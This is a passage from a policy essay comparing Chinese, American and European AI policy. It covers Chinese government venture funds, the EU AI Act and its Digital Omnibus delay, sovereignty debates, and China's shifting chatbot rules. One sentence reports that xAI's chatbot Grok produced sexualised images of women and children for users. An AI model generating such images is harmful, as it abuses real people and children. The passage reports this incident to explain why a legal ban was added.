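Chinese governments also buy shares in young companies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how this works. In a typical fund, a government agency makes the investment decisions and can veto deals, while state-owned companies and banks put in part of the money. Many funds are required or strongly encouraged to invest locally. To find out where the money went, the paper combines two investment databases with China's company register and follows shareholdings down through four layers, because 73% of the money passed through other funds first.

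One study found that 1,863 Chinese government funds had invested $912 billion in the decade up to mid-2023. The average annual investment was comparable to American spending on all industrial policy. About 23% of the money, or $210 billion, went to AI companies. But the study classifies 1.4 million Chinese companies as AI companies based on their registration records, and many probably have little to do with frontier models.

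Chinese government funds invested more often in poorer regions, where private investors are scarce. They also chose AI companies that had made fewer major software products than the companies private funds chose. The government-backed companies then increased their software output faster than those with private backing. Private investors tended to follow the government, which invested first in 71% of cases where both backed the same AI company, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the study.

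Beraja and colleagues think local governments may know things about nearby companies that distant investors don't, and that their choices show private investors which firms fit official policy. Their evidence is that private investors followed much more often when a government fund chose a company directly than when the money arrived through another fund. The fast growth may have other explanations. A company with two products can double its output more easily than one with forty, and a company with a local government as shareholder may win that government's contracts. The study is descriptive and cannot fully separate these causes. The number of software products is also a poor measure of demand for them, and the Stanford summary adds that it is unclear whether the returns justified the cost.

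The $912 billion reflects local interests as well as Beijing's ambition. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, link the growth of these funds since 2014 to a reform of China's Budget Law, which suggests that local governments were partly looking for a new way to spend on industry. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* finds that local leaders' career interests pull the funds away from national goals, and that technology investments are especially hard to supervise. Governments set up an average of 238 local funds a year between 2013 and 2018, but only 115 a year from 2019, after the economy slowed and the rules became stricter.

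### Do the two countries want different things?

Chan's Brookings commentary argues that American and Chinese companies have different priorities in AI. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Chinese companies also want excellent models, according to the commentary, but compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

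Chan gives many examples. Alibaba gets more out of scarce chips by storing the numbers inside its Qwen models less precisely. This can halve the memory the models need. Most leading Chinese models are free to download, and their total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have overtaken those of American models. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. Chinese companies are also selling phones with assistants that can order food or book tickets, expanding robotaxi services abroad and preparing to make thousands of humanoid robots. Chan attributes this pattern to American export controls and smaller budgets, which leave Chinese companies short of compute, and to government programmes such as AI+, which push them towards practical uses.

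If China were really concentrating on adoption, one might expect it to be ahead there. CSIS collected three surveys that disagree.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

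The surveys measure different things. A bank with one trial chatbot counts as an organisation using AI, even if hardly any of its staff have tried it. Microsoft relies largely on data from its own products, which are a poor measure of AI use in China, where most people use Chinese apps. Even on Microsoft's percentages, China would have about 150 million working-age users, compared with 58 million in the United States. The surveys are also at least a year old, which is a long time in a market that all three showed to be growing fast.

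The evidence on physical and digital infrastructure is also mixed. China had about 2 million factory robots in 2024, more than five times as many as the United States, and it generates more than twice as much electricity. But Chinese businesses have been slow to move to cloud computing, which is how most companies would access large models. CSIS concludes that a Chinese advantage in diffusion is unproven. This is compatible with Chan's account of what China is trying to do, but it means the effort has not yet produced a clear lead.

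A bigger objection to the idea that Chinese companies don't want to reach the frontier is that the heads of two of China's most important AI model developers do talk about AGI. Chan names both of them, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. In 2024 Liang told an interviewer that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In September 2025 Wu called AGI only a starting point and said the final goal was AI that surpasses humans. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That is far less than its American rivals spend, but it would be a surprising amount if the company only wanted AI for cheap customer service.

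Chip shortages would make Chinese companies look efficient and practical whether or not they wanted AGI. Their behavior when they can get more compute is a better test. If DeepSeek and Alibaba put most of it into training larger models, the shortages were the main reason for their restraint. Chan's case would be much stronger if they used it to serve more customers.

The two governments seem to differ more than the companies do. Beijing sets targets for adoption and Washington does not, although the American plan's goals also include faster adoption and, as Chan points out, more open models. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials limited imports of it to protect the domestic chip industry, according to Brookings. They passed up computing power that Liang would probably have bought.

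## Europe: growth, regulation and dependence on foreign technology

Like China's government, European governments have to choose between more computing power now and less dependence on American suppliers later, but they have fewer domestic alternatives. Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States, according to *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center (Blancato, 2026).

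The EU calls its goal technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to obtain and run key technology without needing a foreign government's permission. Politicians often use the term as if it also meant growth or support for European companies, but a policy can serve one of these aims and harm another.

### A hospital with a Chinese model and American chips

Imagine a European hospital that uses Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, to summarise patient records, and runs it on Nvidia chips in its own basement. Neither Beijing nor Washington could easily switch it off. The hospital has its own copy of the model, and the chips would go on working even if Nvidia stopped selling to Europe. But Alibaba could stop publishing new versions, and Washington could restrict the hospital's next order of chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration did limit chip exports to many European countries, although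 the Trump administration repealed the rule, as Chhangani and Kumar (2025) recount in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*

If the hospital had rented Anthropic's Fable 5 over the internet, it would have lost access for about two weeks. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals, and it disabled the model for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Access returned after the government relaxed the controls, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. If the hospital's only concern is losing permission to use a model, it is safer keeping a copy of a rival country's model than renting one from an ally.

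Qwen might also have hidden flaws or give answers that follow Chinese censorship rules, and nobody can reliably find such problems by inspecting billions of parameters. *Sovereign AI* (2025) separates control over data, compute, models and norms. In these terms, the hospital controls its data and its current model, depends on America for future compute, and has little say over the norms that Alibaba trained into the model.

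The hospital example also shows why sovereignty differs from growth. If Qwen saves each doctor an hour a day, the hospital becomes more productive no matter who made the model. Dependence may even help growth, because the best and cheapest product is often foreign. It becomes harmful when a supplier raises prices or a government stops the supply. Profits also go abroad, which is part of what worries France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. He warned that Europe was paying heavily for imported American and Chinese AI, according to The National (2026).

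Protectionism shields local producers from foreign competition. A rule that made a hospital buy from France's Mistral would help that company, but the hospital would still need American chips. Self-sufficiency would mean making everything at home, which no country does in AI. Even Nvidia's chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. According to *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), Edler and colleagues define sovereignty more modestly, as keeping room to act while countries depend on one another. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, likewise told Euronews (2026) that sovereignty did not mean working in isolation.

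Under this modest definition, a practical test is how long the hospital could keep working if a supplier withdrew, and how much it would cost to switch. A hospital with spare chips and two models it can run itself might pass without buying anything from a European AI company, though a politician who wants a subsidy for a national champion has little reason to point this out.

### From product safety to competitiveness

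The Commission modelled the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, on the EU's safety rules for products such as lifts and toys, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets set requirements before selling it. The Act extends this approach to fundamental rights, because a program that sorts job applications can discriminate against people without physically hurting anyone. The Act has little to do with sovereignty, and it applies to any AI system on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

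The Act's duties depend on how an AI system is used. The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. For high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and prioritising emergency patients, developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most other uses carry few or no duties. The hospital's record summaries would probably count as low-risk, but a version that ranked emergency patients would be high-risk. The largest fines, for banned practices, are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

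ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the Act. It fitted this scheme badly because one model can serve thousands of uses, so they added separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

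In September 2024, a month after the Act came into force, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report that the Commission had requested. Draghi calculated that the gap between American and EU output had grown from slightly over 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. He blamed slow productivity growth, much of it in technology. About 70% of the world's most important AI models since 2017 had come from the United States, and three American companies had over 65% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider had 2%. Draghi estimated that Europe needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year, or 4.4% to 4.7% of its GDP.

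Draghi also criticised regulation, counting around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. But his report was mainly about investment, energy prices and a market still divided by national borders. Cutting rules cost less than raising €800 billion, and politicians could choose whichever parts of the report suited them.

The Commission's emphasis then changed quickly. The *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February 2025, described earlier meetings as groundwork for AI safety and called for action. It also announced InvestAI, a programme to raise €200 billion. In April the Commission followed with the AI Continent Action Plan, which covers computing power, data, adoption, skills and simpler rules. The plan's main project was a set of "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000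 advanced chips each for training large models. The Commission first planned up to five, with €20 billion from InvestAI, and later seven.

Von der Leyen has said that hospitals should be able to use these centres at an affordable price. With a gigafactory, our hospital would not need to rent computing power from an American cloud company, but the gigafactory would still need American chips. The EU promised to buy $40 billion of them in its 2025 trade agreement with Washington, according to Chhangani and Kumar. Still, chips already in a European building are harder for Washington to cut off than a cloud service, so the gigafactories would reduce dependence even without a European rival to Nvidia.

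In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes two draft laws, one on chips and one on cloud and AI. Von der Leyen justified it by saying that Europe could not "depend on others for the technologies that keep our hospitals running" (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The Commission announced the package nine days before Anthropic disabled Fable 5, so the shutdown did not cause the proposal, though it could strengthen the case for it.

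The cloud proposal sets four levels of protection for public-sector data. Blancato explains that the large American cloud companies would qualify for the lowest level, could reach the second through joint ventures with European majority owners, and would need an exception for the third. The strictest level, which requires full EU control, would cover only about 1% of public-sector data. National governments would enforce the system, so American companies could still win contracts in the more lenient countries.

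EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, listed competitiveness and AI sovereignty first and international cooperation on governance last, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about the dangers of AI. Von der Leyen said the seven gigafactories would cost about €30 billion and that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty more broadly, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

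The four American companies with the largest AI budgets plan to invest about €30 billion ($33 billion at current exchange rates) every 17 days this year. The €500 billion is closer to their scale, but von der Leyen expects it to come from private investors as well as the next EU budget, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that the sums in the June package are also mostly targets for "mobilising" money, meaning the EU would put in a smaller amount and hope that private investors added the rest.

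Even the smaller amount is in doubt. According to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), the gigafactories have yet to get properly under way because member states disagree about how much to spend on competitiveness in the 2028–2034 budget. This budget dispute is stronger evidence of priorities than the speeches are, because nearly every leader favours sovereignty but they have not yet agreed on what to give up for it.

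### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act, in November 2025. It came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for high-risk AI systems, which would have started six days later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

| Rule | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
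|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and emergency triage | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission's official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to decide what a company should measure and how. Regulators presume that a company following an approved standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date by a wide margin. Without standards, the maker of a triage program would have had to guess what proof a regulator would accept.

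To address this problem, the original proposal would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with the dates in the table as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but apply whether or not the standards are ready.

However, late standards cannot fully explain the proposed delay. In July 2025, after the April deadline for the standards had passed, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. The Act also lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late, but it proposed a delay instead. Something else must have made a delay more attractive between July and November.

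Worry about growth is one possible reason for the Omnibus. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September Draghi recommended pausing the high-risk rules, and in November France and Germany called for a one-year delay. The Omnibus was also part of a much wider campaign. EU leaders launched a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and the Commission then proposed ten such packages, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Many of these packages have nothing to do with AI, so late AI standards cannot explain them.

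American pressure is the other possible explanation for the Omnibus, but the proposal would have been an odd concession to Washington. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris in February 2025, and in August Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, so the timing roughly fits. However, the Omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies, and delayed duties that matter a great deal to European manufacturers, banks and employers. Five days after the Commission published it, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was in Brussels, still asking for changes to digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs.

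Parliament and the member states also added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Legislators took up the idea after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised pictures of women and children for users of X. So even while loosening other parts of the law, they were willing to antagonise Musk, one of the most powerful American technology owners.

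Growth worries best explain why the EU reopened the AI Act, and the missing standards explain why it delayed the high-risk duties rather than repealing them. American pressure may have added some urgency, but its effect is much easier to see in the June 2026 package. Blancato writes that the Commission left out a "Buy European" rule for public contracts to avoid American retaliation. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the Commission still asks for another delay, the growth explanation will look stronger.

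### Does regulation hold Europe back?

Supporters of further cuts often say that regulation slows growth, so Europe must deregulate. The argument needs four premises:

1. Europe is falling behind the United States economically, especially in technology.
2. Digital regulation is a substantial cause.
3. Loosening the rules would recover a worthwhile amount of growth.
4. That growth would be worth more than the protection people lost.

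Draghi's figures support the claim that Europe is falling behind, although part of the difference in total output comes from America's faster population growth.

There is also some good evidence that regulation can discourage new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied Google's app store before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the missing apps may have collected data carelessly, but others would probably have become useful products.

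Anu Bradford accepts that rules can be costly but denies that they explain Europe's technology gap with the United States. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she notes that Amazon, Google and Facebook grew up when Europe had few digital rules, yet Europe produced no equivalents. She attributes the gap to other causes. A European start-up has to deal with 27 legal systems and many languages, while an American one can sell to more than 300 million people straight away. Europe's capital markets are small and divided, and its bankruptcy laws punish failure more harshly. The United States has also attracted more of the world's talent. The National Foundation for American Policy reported in 2022 that immigrants had helped found more than half of America's private start-ups worth over $1 billion.

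According to Draghi's figures, EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in the United States, but much of Europe's money sat in bank deposits or went abroad instead of funding young European companies. EU leaders have wanted for years to build a single capital market. According to Euronews (2026), in February 2026 they were aiming to finish a "savings and investments union" by the end of the year, and von der Leyen was prepared to go ahead with a smaller group of countries if necessary.

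Bradford's history is convincing about how the gap began but less so about the present. Weak capital markets may have kept Europe from producing a company like Google in 1998, and the AI Act could still make it harder to produce one now. Regulation and fragmentation also overlap, because when national authorities interpret the same EU law differently, a start-up faces both too many rules and a divided market. This is a reason to enforce EU law more uniformly, which people on both sides of the debate could accept.

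Loosening digital rules would probably bring Europe little growth. The Commission estimated that its digital omnibus proposals, including changes to data rules, would save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The EU's annual output is around €18 trillion, so the saving is less than 0.01% of GDP a year. The estimate leaves out the value of products that looser rules would let companies launch earlier, or launch at all, so the true gain could be several times larger. It would still be small compared with the cost of barriers inside the single market, which the International Monetary Fund has compared to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. The fund's method probably exaggerates those barriers, since it also counts consumers' preference for local products as a barrier.

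Whether growth would be worth the lost protection depends on which rule is relaxed. Delaying checks on hiring programs mostly affects job applicants, who may never learn that a program rejected them unfairly. Dropping the duties on general-purpose models would save money mainly for American companies and leave Europeans with less information about models they cannot build themselves. This would do little for Europe's growth and could set back its sovereignty.

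CERRE instead recommends combining moderate state control with competition law that keeps a few large companies from dominating. It advises the EU to develop this model with the middle powers rather than copy the American or Chinese approach. CERRE's members include Amazon and Microsoft, which one would not expect to want strong competition enforcement.

### Paris, Berlin and London

The French government has the most ambitious view of sovereignty, partly because France has the most to sell, with Mistral and plenty of nuclear power for data centres. The government wants public buyers to prefer European technology, as Blancato notes, and President Emmanuel Macron has called for European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. But a data centre in France can count as a success for a French president even when its owner is foreign. In February 2025 Macron celebrated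 €109 billion of planned AI investment in France, of which investors from the United Arab Emirates had promised between €30 billion and €50 billion.

Germany exports cars and machines worldwide and has more to lose from a trade war. It prefers to keep procurement open to foreign companies, and it has resisted the joint European borrowing that France would like to use for investment. Its main interest in AI is using it in factories. In July 2025 the heads of Siemens and SAP, two of Germany's largest technology companies, called for a fundamental revision of the EU's AI and data rules. Deutsche Telekom's new "industrial AI cloud" in Munich offers German manufacturers a domestic operator, but it runs on Nvidia chips.

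Both governments have also tried to weaken rules that Brussels wanted. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the AI Act's binding duties on general-purpose models with voluntary codes of conduct. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were then trying to compete with OpenAI, and their governments did not want to burden them. The binding duties survived partly because the European Parliament insisted on them, though legislators settled on lighter ones for most models. The duties now fall mainly on American companies.

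Britain can set its own AI rules but has mostly chosen not to. The Labour government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, then repeatedly put off its bill. It has instead tried to attract American investment. When Trump visited in September 2025, the two countries signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, and American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain.

This strategy brings growth sooner than a European gigafactory could, but it leaves Britain more exposed to decisions in Washington. In December 2025 American officials suspended work on the deal because they wanted concessions on other trade issues, including food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies. Six months later, the order to Anthropic applied to British citizens as it did to everyone else outside the United States.

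## Political control as a goal, and how China trades it against growth

In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign customers, using a power over companies that people more often associate with China. Power over companies is only one of at least four meanings of "control" in AI policy, and a government can want one without wanting the others.

### Four meanings of control

Information control is power over what people can read, watch and say. For example, Chinese chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", so they typically refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Control over firms is power over what companies do and who owns them. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start.

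Governments of all kinds also use the law to protect the public from harms such as fraud with cloned voices. Human control means people can correct an AI system or switch it off.

These meanings can overlap in a single episode. In September 2020 a Chinese magazine described how the algorithms of two food-delivery apps set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and some died. The article caused an outcry, and the rules on recommendation algorithms that China finished the next year included protection for workers whose hours and pay are set by algorithms. Sheehan reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that people who advised on the rules named the article as the reason. One of the companies, Meituan, later said that its algorithm made four estimates of each delivery time and chose the longest. The workers gained some legal protection but not the right to organise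 for it, as police often detained riders who led strikes.

Outsiders can easily confuse two meanings of control in Xi Jinping's phrase that AI must stay "under human control", which also appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative he introduced in October 2023. Readers who know about Chinese censorship might think it means that the Party should control AI, while those who worry about dangerous AI might read it as a promise that people will be able to shut such systems down. The second reading is closer, because the initiative also calls for AI that people can monitor and trace. But the phrase doesn't specify which humans should be in charge, and it doesn't commit China to any specific action.

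Some Chinese policy terms have more than one meaning, which adds to the confusion. *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (Ren, 2025) lists AI that is "safe, reliable, controllable" among Beijing's priorities. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Until late 2022, "AI safety" in China mostly meant control of content, according to Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Officials also use the word for controllable, *kekong*, to describe chips whose supply no foreign government can cut off.

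Foreign officials may read such language as only about censorship and dismiss a real interest in keeping AI systems under human control, or read it as only about human control and mistake China's content rules for work on preventing dangerous AI. A company can train its chatbot to avoid every forbidden question about Taiwan without knowing whether the model would resist being shut down.

### Information control in the United States

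American leaders also care about what AI tells people. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One of Trump's complaints was that an image generator had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

The order's standard of neutrality is political. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, and lists critical race theory and unconscious bias among the concepts to keep out of models, but gives no example of a dogma popular with conservatives. Officials who enforce it therefore have a much clearer idea of what counts as left-wing bias than of what counts as right-wing bias.

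But the order is far weaker than China's rules. It covers only government purchases, and it says the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold privately. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing any ideological judgments built into its model, for example by publishing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Models for national security systems can be exempt. Americans can still use a chatbot that fails the test, but a Chinese company needs official clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public.

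The order could still affect ordinary users. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts might adjust the model it sells to everyone. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had done this to please the government or for its own reasons.

The United States and China differ less in their control over firms. The US government has told Anthropic whom it may serve and has bought shares in key suppliers. However, American companies can challenge the government in court and pay for campaigns against its policies. In China, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from public view for months after criticising the country's financial regulators in 2020.

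### When Beijing tightens and when it loosens

China's leaders want both control and growth, but restrictions on companies can slow new products and scare investors. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens its rules when it feels technologically strong and the economy is sound, because it can then tolerate these effects. In their account, Beijing loosens the rules when China seems to be falling behind or the economy is weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

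| Era | Economic growth | How leaders saw China's AI | Lead agency | Main policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | About 6.5% a year | Catching up | Ministry of Science and Technology | National AI plan (2017) |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Level or ahead | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
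| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Behind | CAC and NDRC | Generative AI measures (2023) |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Weak | Near the frontier | Unclear | Labelling rules (2025) |

In the Go-Go Era, ministries and local governments competed to support AI companies and put few restrictions on them. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. China's internet regulator, the CAC, had only a marginal role.

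By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed its shares in New York. The CAC also began regulating algorithms. News and video apps had begun to choose stories for each user, so people might never see the headlines the Party wanted them to read. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) calls information control a central goal of China's early AI rules, though the rules cover much else.

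Some of the new requirements had little effect. For example, it was unclear what an app had to do to "actively transmit positive energy". But users gained the right to turn off personalised recommendations, and companies had to register algorithms that could influence public opinion. That registry later gave the CAC a way to supervise chatbots.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed China's leaders that they had been too confident. The United States had restricted chip exports the month before, and protests against pandemic lockdowns broke out in several Chinese cities. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. According to Singer and Sheehan, this combination persuaded the leadership to give up some control to catch up.

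### How China rewrote its chatbot rules in 2023

The loosening is easiest to see in China's rules on generative AI, because both the draft and the final text are public. The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of both their training data and their chatbots' answers. If officials had applied it literally, no company could have offered a chatbot legally, because chatbots learn from more text than anyone could check and sometimes make things up even when that text is accurate.

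Chinese scholars held meetings and published articles proposing changes. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie to invited users a month earlier, quietly lobbied for a less strict text. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, also name Xiaomi and four facial-recognition companies among those whose comments seem to have influenced the final text. Some critics used the Party's own language of security. For example, the law professor Wang Liming argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically, as cited in Zou and Zhang's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (2025).

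The final text came out in July and took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft with the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is accurate | Companies must take effective steps to make it more accurate |
| Forbidden answers | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and correct them promptly, and report them |
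| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | Not clearly exempt | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Fines set by the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though fines under other laws still apply |

The largest fine in the draft was only about $14,000, so its removal probably made little difference to Baidu. The new wording on accuracy mattered far more to companies, because they could now comply by making a reasonable effort. Some of the wording is still vague, and *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) suggests this may be deliberate. Vague rules let regulators become stricter later without changing the text.

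Beijing mainly reduced what companies had to do and gave up very little control over what chatbots could say. The July text kept the duty to uphold core socialist values and the ban on content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. It added a ban on harming the nation's image and a procedure for blocking foreign chatbots that break Chinese rules.

A technical standard from February 2024 shows how officials try to limit the commercial harm from censorship. Companies test each model on one set of questions that it should refuse and another that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Without the second test, a company could satisfy the censors with a chatbot that refused nearly everything, which would be useless to customers.

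The CAC had issued the draft measures alone, but seven bodies signed the final text, and the NDRC, the planning agency, signed second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan write that the order of signatures on a major Chinese regulation reflects bureaucratic influence, which affects budgets and careers. Agencies can also ask for changes in return for signing. When China's competition regulator signed on to the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, the final version gained a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, which Sheehan thinks the regulator probably requested. The NDRC's signature gave an agency that favours growth a formal role in regulating AI companies.

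It is less clear how much of the text the NDRC changed. According to Sun and Zeng, the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period closed. Many of the changes also match requests from companies and scholars. The signature may therefore be better evidence of who would influence later decisions than of who softened this text.

By early September 2023, eleven companies reportedly had permission to offer chatbots to the public. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services that year and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan take the increase as a sign that regulators had become confident that companies could censor their models. They also suggest that chatbots may worry the Party less than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches only one person, not the millions who might see a forbidden post. If so, Beijing could have relaxed its rules even if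 it had not felt weak.

### How well the theory holds up

The four eras contain only three changes of direction, and much else was happening at the time of each change. The crackdown coincided with the pandemic, the Party's hundredth anniversary and Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality. Any of these could have made leaders stricter with technology companies.

The Go-Go Era also fits Singer and Sheehan's account poorly. They write that technological confidence and economic growth moved in opposite directions for the first time in 2025, but they also report that the economy grew by about 6.5% a year between 2017 and 2020, while leaders believed that China was behind in AI. Policy was loose in those years, which suggests that technological confidence matters more than growth. A simpler explanation is that regulators had not yet worked out what to regulate, and they acknowledge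 that the technology was new.

Scandals and ambitious agencies can explain some of the rules without reference to a cycle. In August 2019 Zao, an app that put users' faces into film scenes, became the most downloaded in China and caused a public outcry over privacy. The CAC issued rules on fake video that November, during the supposedly permissive era. According to Sheehan, the CAC also spent years establishing itself as the main regulator of deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, until the Party's Central Committee put both on its agenda in December 2020.

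The theory has been harder to test since early 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model restored Beijing's technological confidence, but venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. The theory predicts that confidence leads to tighter rules and economic weakness to looser ones, but it doesn't specify which matters more, so either result could seem to support it. Singer and Sheehan themselves say that China's policy has become harder to predict.

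Some of Beijing's next steps look like tighter political control. In March 2025 it adopted rules that require companies to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Officials reportedly began to screen DeepSeek's potential investors, and some employees had to hand in their passports. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. Among other things, the chatbots would have to remind users that they are talking to a machine, and a person would have to step in when a user threatens suicide. An amended Cybersecurity Law with higher penalties came into force on 1 January 2026 (Wang, 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*).

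The labelling rules are weak evidence that DeepSeek's success made Beijing stricter, because the CAC had published a draft in September 2024, four months before R1 came out. The rules also serve more than one purpose, since labels can help people spot a fake video of a relative asking for money, and hidden data can help police trace political satire. The proposed rules on human-like chatbots are largely about protecting vulnerable users, which many democracies also want to do. The restrictions on DeepSeek's staff and investors are clearer examples of political control, but they are meant to keep valuable knowledge in China rather than to control what people read.

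Beijing has held back from the biggest step it could take, a comprehensive AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft law, but the 2025 plan dropped it, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law Recent Developments*. Worry about the economy fits this timing better than technological confidence alone, which would predict the opposite, because the law was listed while China felt behind and dropped after DeepSeek's breakthrough. The AI+ programme also suggests that economic worry played a part.

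On 3 November 2026 the NDRC said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. This may mean that political control is becoming a higher priority again. But the announcement came from the planning agency rather than the internet regulator, and companies may welcome a law that replaces vague rules with clear ones. New powers over what models say or who owns AI companies would support the idea that Beijing tightens political control when it is confident, while a law mainly about testing and liability would be little evidence either way.

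Even if the cycle is hard to prove, the bargaining in 2023 shows that concern about growth can soften China's rules on companies. There is less evidence that a weak economy would lead the Party to allow political criticism.

### When control helps innovation

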